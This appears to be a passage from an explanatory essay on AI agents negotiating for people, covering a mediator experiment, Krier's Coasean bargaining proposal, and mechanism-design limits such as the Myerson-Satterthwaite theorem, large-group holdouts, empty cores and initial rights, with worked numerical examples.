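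Training an agent on one person's views might work better. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trained models to act for individuals in group decisions, but tested them with a model of people's payoffs instead of asking the people themselves. The paper concludes that validation with real people is still needed.

### A mediator that hears both sides

An AI system can also mediate between the parties instead of representing one of them. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested such a mediator on people. In January 2026, 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants could earn a bonus based on how good the final deal was for their own side.

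In half of the experiment, the pair's own agreement was final. In the other half, the mediator, GPT-4.1, stepped in after the two had agreed:

1. It interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence about what else mattered to them.
2. It used both interviews to write a new proposal.
3. Each person accepted or rejected the proposal privately.
4. The new deal replaced the old one only if both accepted.

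People have a reason to be open once the price is settled. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, but revealing it afterward carries little risk and may lead to a faster transfer that suits both sides.

Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 with the mediator and 4.90 without. People also rated the mediated deal as fairer. The mediator left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms that people had not thought to include, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had written any such terms themselves.

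Some of the gain may have come from the attention, since people may feel better about a deal after someone asks about their needs and offers them an improvement. The comparison group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko also measured self-reported satisfaction, not the value of the extra terms, and the stakes were small. The high acceptance rate is still encouraging. In an earlier study of negotiation software that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal, partly because the pairs had to reopen talks with each other.

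A mediator also needs both sides' trust, because it knows what each would prefer to hide. Yang and Nyarko call theirs an "information fiduciary", meaning that it owes duties to both parties. Some legal scholars doubt that a company can be loyal to its users when it also has duties to its shareholders. The experiment avoided this conflict because nobody was trying to profit from the participants' secrets, but a commercial mediator might face it.

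The mediator had duties only to the buyer and the seller. Although this matters little in the sale of a web address, it matters a great deal for the two water companies, because a mediator that learned both companies' pumping schedules might find a plan that earned each of them more by taking even more water from the village, and both would accept it.

Adding parties to a negotiation helps only if the right ones are included. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators in larger groups, includes talks over a drought in a fictional river basin. The parties are four states, an environment ministry and a water authority. Farmers use the most water but have no representative of their own, and one of the options is to ignore the environment for now.

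A mediator that joins after a deal is agreed may also be too late to help a party that did badly in it. Suppose the first Aberdeen deal has passed and a mediator proposes the second, which would raise the Green Alliance's score from 22 to 77. The neighbouring cities and the governor would each lose five points, so they would refuse. Both would have accepted the second deal before the first was agreed, because it gives them scores well above their minimums. García and colleagues found that this is typical of the game, where improving almost any acceptable deal for one party makes another worse off. The web address negotiation was different because most pairs had settled little besides the price, which left many terms they could add without making either side worse off.

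## The proposal to let personal AI agents bargain over pollution and land use

The village on the river had no agent, and the Green Alliance at Aberdeen had one that the other parties could overrule. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes giving everyone an AI agent that can bargain over whatever affects them, so that no one affected by a deal like the water companies' would be left out of the negotiation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

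Krier argues that governments regulate smoke, noise and building because transaction costs keep the people affected from making their own deals. But officials do not know who minds what, so their rules treat trivial and serious harms alike. Krier imagines an agent that learns what its user wants over many conversations. It might learn that you tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or that you would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the trip. The agent could then negotiate with millions of others in seconds. Krier expects legal work that now costs $10,000 to cost pennies.

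The idea has some official backing. In a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs and pictures agents as people's "faithful representatives".

### A truck and a street

In Krier's first example, a delivery truck could take a shortcut down a street where a child with asthma lives. The agent for the child's family sets a high price for diesel fumes. The truck's agent compares the total "clean air fee" for the street with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option.

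Suppose the street has 20 households. The family would accept $2 for each truck that passes, and the other 19 households would accept five cents each, so the fee is $2.95 per truck. A truck that saves $4 by using the street pays and drives through, while one that saves $2 goes around. A ban would stop both trucks and lose the $1.05 net gain from the first. With no rule, both would drive through, and the second would do 95 cents more harm than good.

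Nobody could run such a scheme by hand, because collecting a household's five cents would cost far more than that. Everyone's agents could also adjust the fee to the circumstances, for example by dropping it to zero when a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital. Krier proposes that software hold the money until the truck has passed, and that courts deal with companies that refuse to pay.

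### A developer and the neighbours

The second example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Today the result depends on who has more influence over the planning authority. Under Krier's proposal, the developer must find a price that every homeowner would accept. If the homeowners want more than the site is worth to the developer, nothing gets built. Otherwise the building goes up and the homeowners are better off too.

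If every homeowner has a veto, each can hold out for most of the developer's gain. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone receives the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that residents then do best by answering honestly, since overstating their price may prevent the deal and doesn't increase their payment.

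Paying every resident the same price can block a worthwhile project. Suppose three residents would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 as compensation for a project worth $150,000 to the developer. The harm totals $90,000, so the project would create a surplus of $60,000. But a common price has to satisfy the third resident, so the developer would have to pay each resident $60,000. That comes to $180,000, which is more than the project is worth to the developer.

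If the project is worth 200, honest entries produce a deal at 180. But the third resident can gain 6 by entering 66 instead, which raises the total to 198. Either of the others could do the same, because the highest entry sets everyone's payment. The risk that the deal will fail does little to deter the third resident in particular, whose payment of 60 under an honest deal only just covers their loss from the project.

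Residents may not know what the project is worth, so overstating is risky, but the risk is often worth taking. If the third resident thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the others are honest, the resident does best by entering 80. The deal then succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 40% if the resident is honest. It would be worthwhile 70% of the time.

Other payment rules have different faults. The table assumes a project worth 150:

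| What each resident receives | Payments | Total | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest minimum anyone entered | 60, 60, 60 | 180 | The deal fails |
| Their own entry | 10, 20, 60 | 90 | Everyone gains by overstating |
| The most they could have entered without stopping the deal | 70, 80, 120 | 270 | Somebody else must supply 120 |
| An amount fixed in advance | 20, 35, 80 | 135 | The deal fails if one amount is too low |

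Under the third rule, residents do best by answering honestly, because a resident's entry affects only whether the deal happens, not what that resident gets, but the rule is unaffordable. Fixed amounts seem the most practical choice, since residents only have to say yes or no. AI could help set the amounts by estimating how much noise and shade each house would get.

### Taxing the price people name

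One of Krier's two safeguards against residents who name absurd prices is a tax. People would regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim, based on an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger.

The right tax rate is hard to find because the tax encourages honesty only when its rate is close to the yearly chance of a deal, which differs from street to street. Suppose the tax is 5% a year and the third resident's entry sets that resident's payment. Claiming 66 instead of the true 60 costs an extra 0.3 a year in tax. If the chance of a deal is 20% a year, the higher claim brings in an extra 1.2 a year on average, so the resident still gains by overstating. If the chance is 1%, the resident does better to claim too little, since a claim of 50 saves 0.5 a year in tax and loses only 0.1 a year on average from being underpaid.

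People who tell the truth also pay it. A family that honestly needs $60,000 to put up with the building would pay $3,000 a year to keep its surroundings as they are, while a neighbour who would accept $10,000 would pay $500.

The other safeguard is more promising. When a project fails, the people who would have lived in the new building, or paid lower rents because of it, seldom know that they have lost anything. With agents, they could join the bargaining. If future tenants would gain 40 from the project worth 150, they could contribute 30. The developer could then pay the residents 180, and the failed deal would go ahead.

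Krier would go further and require any group that blocks a project to compensate the people who lose by it. In this example, the three residents would owe the tenants 40 for refusing. That would make the right to refuse much weaker than the veto Krier started with, and it would give the tenants a reason to exaggerate their loss.

### What Krier would not leave to prices

Krier wants prices to settle commercial matters such as delivery routes. For community values, each person's agent would have one equal vote, however rich that person is. The proposal is unclear about which issues belong in each category. Krier gives neighbourhood character as an example of something to decide by equal votes, yet uses prices to settle the dispute over the ugly building, which is about neighbourhood character. The choice of method matters because a rich minority would prefer prices and a poor majority would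 usually prefer votes, and somebody has to make that choice before the agents start.

Under the proposal, the state still defines rights, enforces contracts and bans whatever nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to make a devastating pathogen. Krier concedes the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority enforces them. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records of every deal would make this politically damaging.

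Krier suggests public funding for people who cannot afford a good agent, similar to public defenders or Sweden's school vouchers. Vouchers could cover voting, health care and education but not disputes over garage parking. Because officials would have to decide what is essential, Krier also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like. The experiments on unequal agents suggest that even a basic agent could help a great deal. But a voucher covers only the agent and doesn't give the person it represents any money to bargain with.

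### Better markets

Krier's case is stronger if agents can also improve the rules of a market. Shahidi and colleagues argue that economists have long known of good market designs that require too much effort from people. The deferred acceptance algorithm of 1962, for example, matches applicants to places so that no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It requires every applicant to rank the options, and people don't want to rank a thousand apartments. A person's agent could build the ranking from a paragraph about their tastes and from what they have liked before.

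The same skill would help residents estimate what shade, traffic or a lost view is worth to them. But Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make more mistakes when people care about many things at once. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may weigh dozens of features. A neighbour judging a new building also has many things to weigh. The agents in Anthropic's book swap often misjudged even a person's taste in books.

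Some friction in bargaining should remain. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI-written job applications have flooded employers, who now find it harder to pick the right candidate. A developer's agent could likewise send a town a hundred proposals a day to find the street that would accept the lowest payment. They expect other platforms to respond with a small charge for each message or listing. That would work here too, though it would restore some of the friction that agents removed. A bargaining club would also have to check identities, or one resident could invent fifty neighbours and collect their payments.

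Fast agents can still fail to agree for trivial reasons. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. The companies that run the agents may also not want bargaining to be easy. Krier relies on competition between providers to keep agents loyal. But in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues' chapter, Rothschild warns that large platforms could restrict which agents can talk to each other. This would make it harder to leave a platform and let the platforms keep much of the gain.

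### Auctions with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a way to stop rich people's agents from outbidding everyone else, adapted from a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each person would get the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority on a busy system.

The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits and their agents bid for two time slots on a shared computer. Ana pays 60 for tonight and has 40 left, while Ben pays 10 for tomorrow and has 90 left. The result passes if neither would swap their slot and leftover credits for the other's.

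Tomašev and colleagues note that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that the auction ignores the wishes of people who have no agent or do not want one. Another difficulty is whether to let people sell their credits. If sales are allowed, those who need cash will sell, and the rich will again hold most of the bidding power. But a ban would stop people from selling credits to buy groceries, even if they would rather have groceries than a quiet street.

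### Private information

Economists have studied for decades whether better rules could fix the bargaining club. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the simple case of one buyer and one seller, who each know what an object is worth to them but have only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. They proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, no set of rules can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more without either leaving one party expecting to lose by taking part or requiring someone else to add money.

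The proof covers every form of bargaining, including any that AI agents might invent. A broker could replace any procedure by asking both parties for their true values and then playing their best strategies for them. The outcome would be the same and neither party would have a reason to lie to the broker, so the proof only has to consider rules under which people are honest. These rules must reward honesty, and the rewards add up to more than the deal is worth, as they did when three residents had to receive 270 from a project worth 150.

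Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. Suppose the least a single homeowner would accept and the most a developer would pay are each between 0 and 100. Under the best possible rules, they make a deal only if the developer's value is at least 25 higher than the homeowner's. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same moment and splitting the difference if the developer's is higher. A homeowner who would accept 40 does best to ask for 51.7. A developer who would pay 60 offers 48.3, so they miss a deal worth a combined 20 to them. A developer who would pay 70 offers 55, and they trade at 53.3.

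In this case, 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the smaller ones and account for only 16% of the possible gain. For all of them to go through, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy averaging 16.7 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from perfect trading. Private information therefore causes a real but limited loss when only two parties are involved.

Lower bargaining costs do not remove the problem, because the theorem already assumes there are none. Changing one of its other assumptions can help. If everyone knows that a project is worth more than the harm it does, a fixed price between the two will work. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade is sometimes possible if people's wealth affects how much they value the object. Research reviewed in the same paper finds that large markets also come close to efficiency. An efficient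 deal is therefore more likely for Krier's truck, which can choose among many streets, than for the developer, who may need one particular site.

Agents could also give each other proof of some private information. A developer's agent could show audited accounts, and a family's agent could prove that a child has asthma, but neither can prove how much its principal minds losing a view.

### Large groups

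Bargaining gets harder as the group grows. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person's gain or loss is known only to that person and is unrelated to the others'. As the number of people rises, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

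Suppose a factory is worth $7 per resident to its owner. Six in ten residents would not mind it, and the rest would each suffer a $10 loss. In a town of 1,000, the factory is worth $7,000 and does about $4,000 of harm, so it should go ahead. But the residents who would be harmed will not agree for less than $10, and the others can falsely claim the same loss. One more false claim among 1,000 hardly affects the result, so nothing discourages residents from making one. The owner would have to pay almost everyone $10, about $10,000 in all, and so gives up. If the town had only one resident, a false claim of $10 would make the deal fail and that resident would lose the payment, so they would have a reason not to lie.

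The reverse problem arises if the factory has the right to pollute, as Neeman explains in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (1999). The residents must then pay the factory to stop, and each understates the harm in the hope that the others will pay.

Easier bargaining may even make matters worse here. Krier suggests that 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price. That would solve the problem of gathering them, but it would also create a group so large that each resident's honesty stops mattering.

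Neeman proposes splitting the right between the factory and the residents. The factory might be free to run at up to 40% of capacity, for example, while residents could forbid anything above that. A resident who exaggerates the harm might have to help pay for a cut below 40%, and one who understates it might be paid too little for an increase above 40%. With the right split, the temptations to exaggerate and to understate balance, and an efficient deal is possible. In some cases an arbitrator has to force the result on people, but a good split limits how much force is needed.

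*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) offers another solution. If the harm depends largely on something that affects everyone, such as how toxic the smoke is, each resident's claim is evidence about the others'. A mediator who sees all the claims can therefore make lying less attractive, and worthwhile projects can go ahead even in large towns. Agents with air sensors and shared medical research could make claims easier to compare. But in the simplest version of Pesendorfer's model, the cheapest scheme compensates people who report harm only if everybody else reports it too. Payments would be rare but enormous, and few families would accept that as compensation for a child's asthma.

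The town could also decide by majority vote instead of requiring unanimity. If the factory's owner offered every resident $6, the 600 who do not mind the factory would vote yes and gain $3,600 between them. The owner would keep $1,000, and the 400 who suffer would lose a combined $1,600 even after being paid. Equal votes would get the factory built by letting the majority override the minority, as it did with the Green Alliance.

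### Deals that never settle

A third problem arises even when everybody knows everything. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described two polluting firms, A and B, and a laundry, C, that their smoke harms. The firms have the right to pollute. They earn the following profits, which Coase (1981), in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, sets out in a reply:

| Who makes a deal | Their profit |
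|---|---|
| Nobody | A $3,000, B $8,000, C $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 together |
| A and C | $31,000 together |
| B and C | $36,000 together |
| All three, with A and B closed | $40,000 together |

The best outcome is for the laundry to pay both firms to close. But however the three divide the money, some pair can do better by leaving. To stop any pair from leaving, A and B must get at least $15,000 between them, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. These amounts add up to $82,000, but that counts each firm twice, so the three would need at least $41,000, and they have only $40,000.

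Suppose they agree on $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C can leave and make $36,000 together, which is $750 more than their combined shares. A, now down to $3,000, can then win C over with a better offer, after which B approaches A, and so on. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, meaning that under any division, some group can do better by leaving.

Coase replied that real contracts bind people for a period and carry penalties. A and B could promise to pay the laundry $10,000 if they reopened, and the laundry could promise $20,000 to either firm if it made a separate deal with the other. Nobody would then gain by leaving. All three would want such a contract because, by Coase's calculation, endless switching between deals would leave them with average profits of $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, less than each would get from the three-way deal.

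Cheaper bargaining does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because fast agents could switch partners thousands of times before anyone signed. Higher bargaining costs can help, as the title of Robson (2012), *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, suggests. In the example, the three-way deal could hold if arranging a breakaway deal used up at least $667 of its profit. Cheaper enforcement, by contrast, would let agents use Coase's solution more often, if they can write penalties into a contract and have software collect them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of how well language-model agents negotiate and carry out their own contracts, an ability it describes as largely unexplored.

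Penalties also bind only those who sign. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that hurt one another, through the markets they all sell in, when they replace workers with AI. They would be better off if all held back, but each gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. The paper concludes that even free negotiation would fail, because each firm does best by staying out of an agreement that the others sign. A firm's deal with its own workers would not help either, because the harm falls on other firms.

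The laundry's earnings also depend on whether it has the right to forbid the smoke. If it did, it would earn $40,000 without any deal, and it could not earn more by pairing with A or B. A and B would then earn nothing.

### Who has the right at the start

Krier accepts that agents cannot decide who starts with which right, and calls that decision "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Krier proposes starting with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and changing them democratically, with agents helping citizens to deliberate.

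That answer fits badly with Krier's own examples. In one, a truck company pays residents to use their street, which makes sense only if the residents have the right to keep trucks out. On most public roads they do not. Under existing law, the 20 households would have to pay the company to send its truck another way. If using the street saves the company $2, they would need to raise between $2 and $2.95, probably mostly from the family with the sick child. Homeowners generally cannot veto a neighbour's building either. The appealing version of the proposal therefore needs new laws that give residents these rights before the bargaining begins, and truck companies and developers would fight those laws.

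Who holds the rights at the start may also determine what gets built. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Someone might want $60,000 to lose a view but pay only $30,000 to save it. If blocking the view is worth $45,000 to a developer, the view survives only if the resident starts with the right to it. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this bias or respect it.

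### Poor neighbourhoods

Krier also raises the case of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells pollution rights cheaply. Suppose a factory would be worth $10 million in either of two towns, each with 10,000 residents, and would do the same damage to people's health. Residents of the rich town would want $2,000 each to accept it, or $20 million in total, while residents of the poor town would accept $200 each, or $2 million in total. The factory goes to the poor town, and an economist who measures value by what people will pay or accept would call that efficient.

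Krier replies that agents would let poor residents bargain together, like a union. A well-run coalition might get each resident close to $1,000, the most the factory could pay, instead of $200. But the factory would still go to the poor town, because coalitions and vouchers raise the price that poor people get for their health without changing why they sell it.

Equal votes would help if the poor town could vote the factory down, although its residents might reasonably prefer the money. A ban on the most harmful pollution would protect their health but deny them the payment. The most direct remedy is better public support from outside the bargaining system, which would reduce the pressure to accept pollution for money.

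### Paying firms not to do harm

A firm with the right to pollute can threaten harm it never meant to cause in order to be paid not to cause it, much like a water company that announces plans to pump. For example, a factory might lose $5,000 a month by running a night shift, while the noise would cost its neighbours $30,000. The factory has no reason to run the shift, but its agent could still announce one. The residents' agents might then pay up to $30,000 to prevent it, because they cannot tell whether the shift would be profitable.

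High transaction costs now make this kind of threat pointless. The factory cannot profit if collecting money from 1,000 households costs $40,000, but the threat becomes profitable if agents cut that cost to $1,000. The problem resembles extortion between AI systems, except that the victims are households that cannot easily move away.

Threats can also undermine consent. In Segal (1999), *Contracting with Externalities*, one party makes deals with many others, and each deal affects everyone. If that party can make its treatment of each person depend on how the others respond, it can reach an efficient outcome by threatening anyone who refuses with the worst possible result. A developer might tell each household that the tallest wall will face its garden if it is the only one to refuse. Every household may then sign, including some that would have been better off if the developer had never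 come. The method fails in very large groups with some uncertainty, because no single reply has much effect.

Krier does not directly address threats to pollute that are made only to extract payment, but the proposal's own tools allow two possible responses. The law could treat these threats as extortion, though a regulator would have to distinguish a night shift invented to extract payment from one the factory really planned to run. Alternatively, residents could start with the right to quiet, so the factory could not demand payment for staying quiet. A compromise, under which residents pay only for cuts below a firm's past pollution level, would stop new threats but reward the firms that had polluted most.

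### Children and future people

Krier's first example is about a child, but the parents own the agent and keep the fee. Most parents would put their child's lungs first, but a family behind on the rent might not, and the child would have no say in the price. Giving people equal votes would not protect the child either, since children do not vote. Courts already appoint guardians to represent children in some lawsuits, and a child's agent could answer to a similar guardian. That would be expensive for a 30-second dispute about a truck, so a legal limit on fumes near homes with sick children looks more workable than a price.

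People who are not yet born cannot have an agent that learns their wishes. Today's homeowners protect them to some extent, because a house that becomes unpleasant to live in will sell for less. This protection is much weaker against damage in the distant future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $7,600 today, so a company could buy the right to cause it for roughly that amount.

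A public trustee could bargain for future residents, with the power to veto lasting damage or a fund that sets aside part of each payment for them. The trustee's agent would still have to guess what those residents will want, and the simulations of Koreans gave poor answers even for living people who had already filled in the survey. Guessing that future residents will want clean water is easier than guessing what they would accept as compensation for losing it, so there is a case for protecting such things by law and keeping them out of the bargaining.
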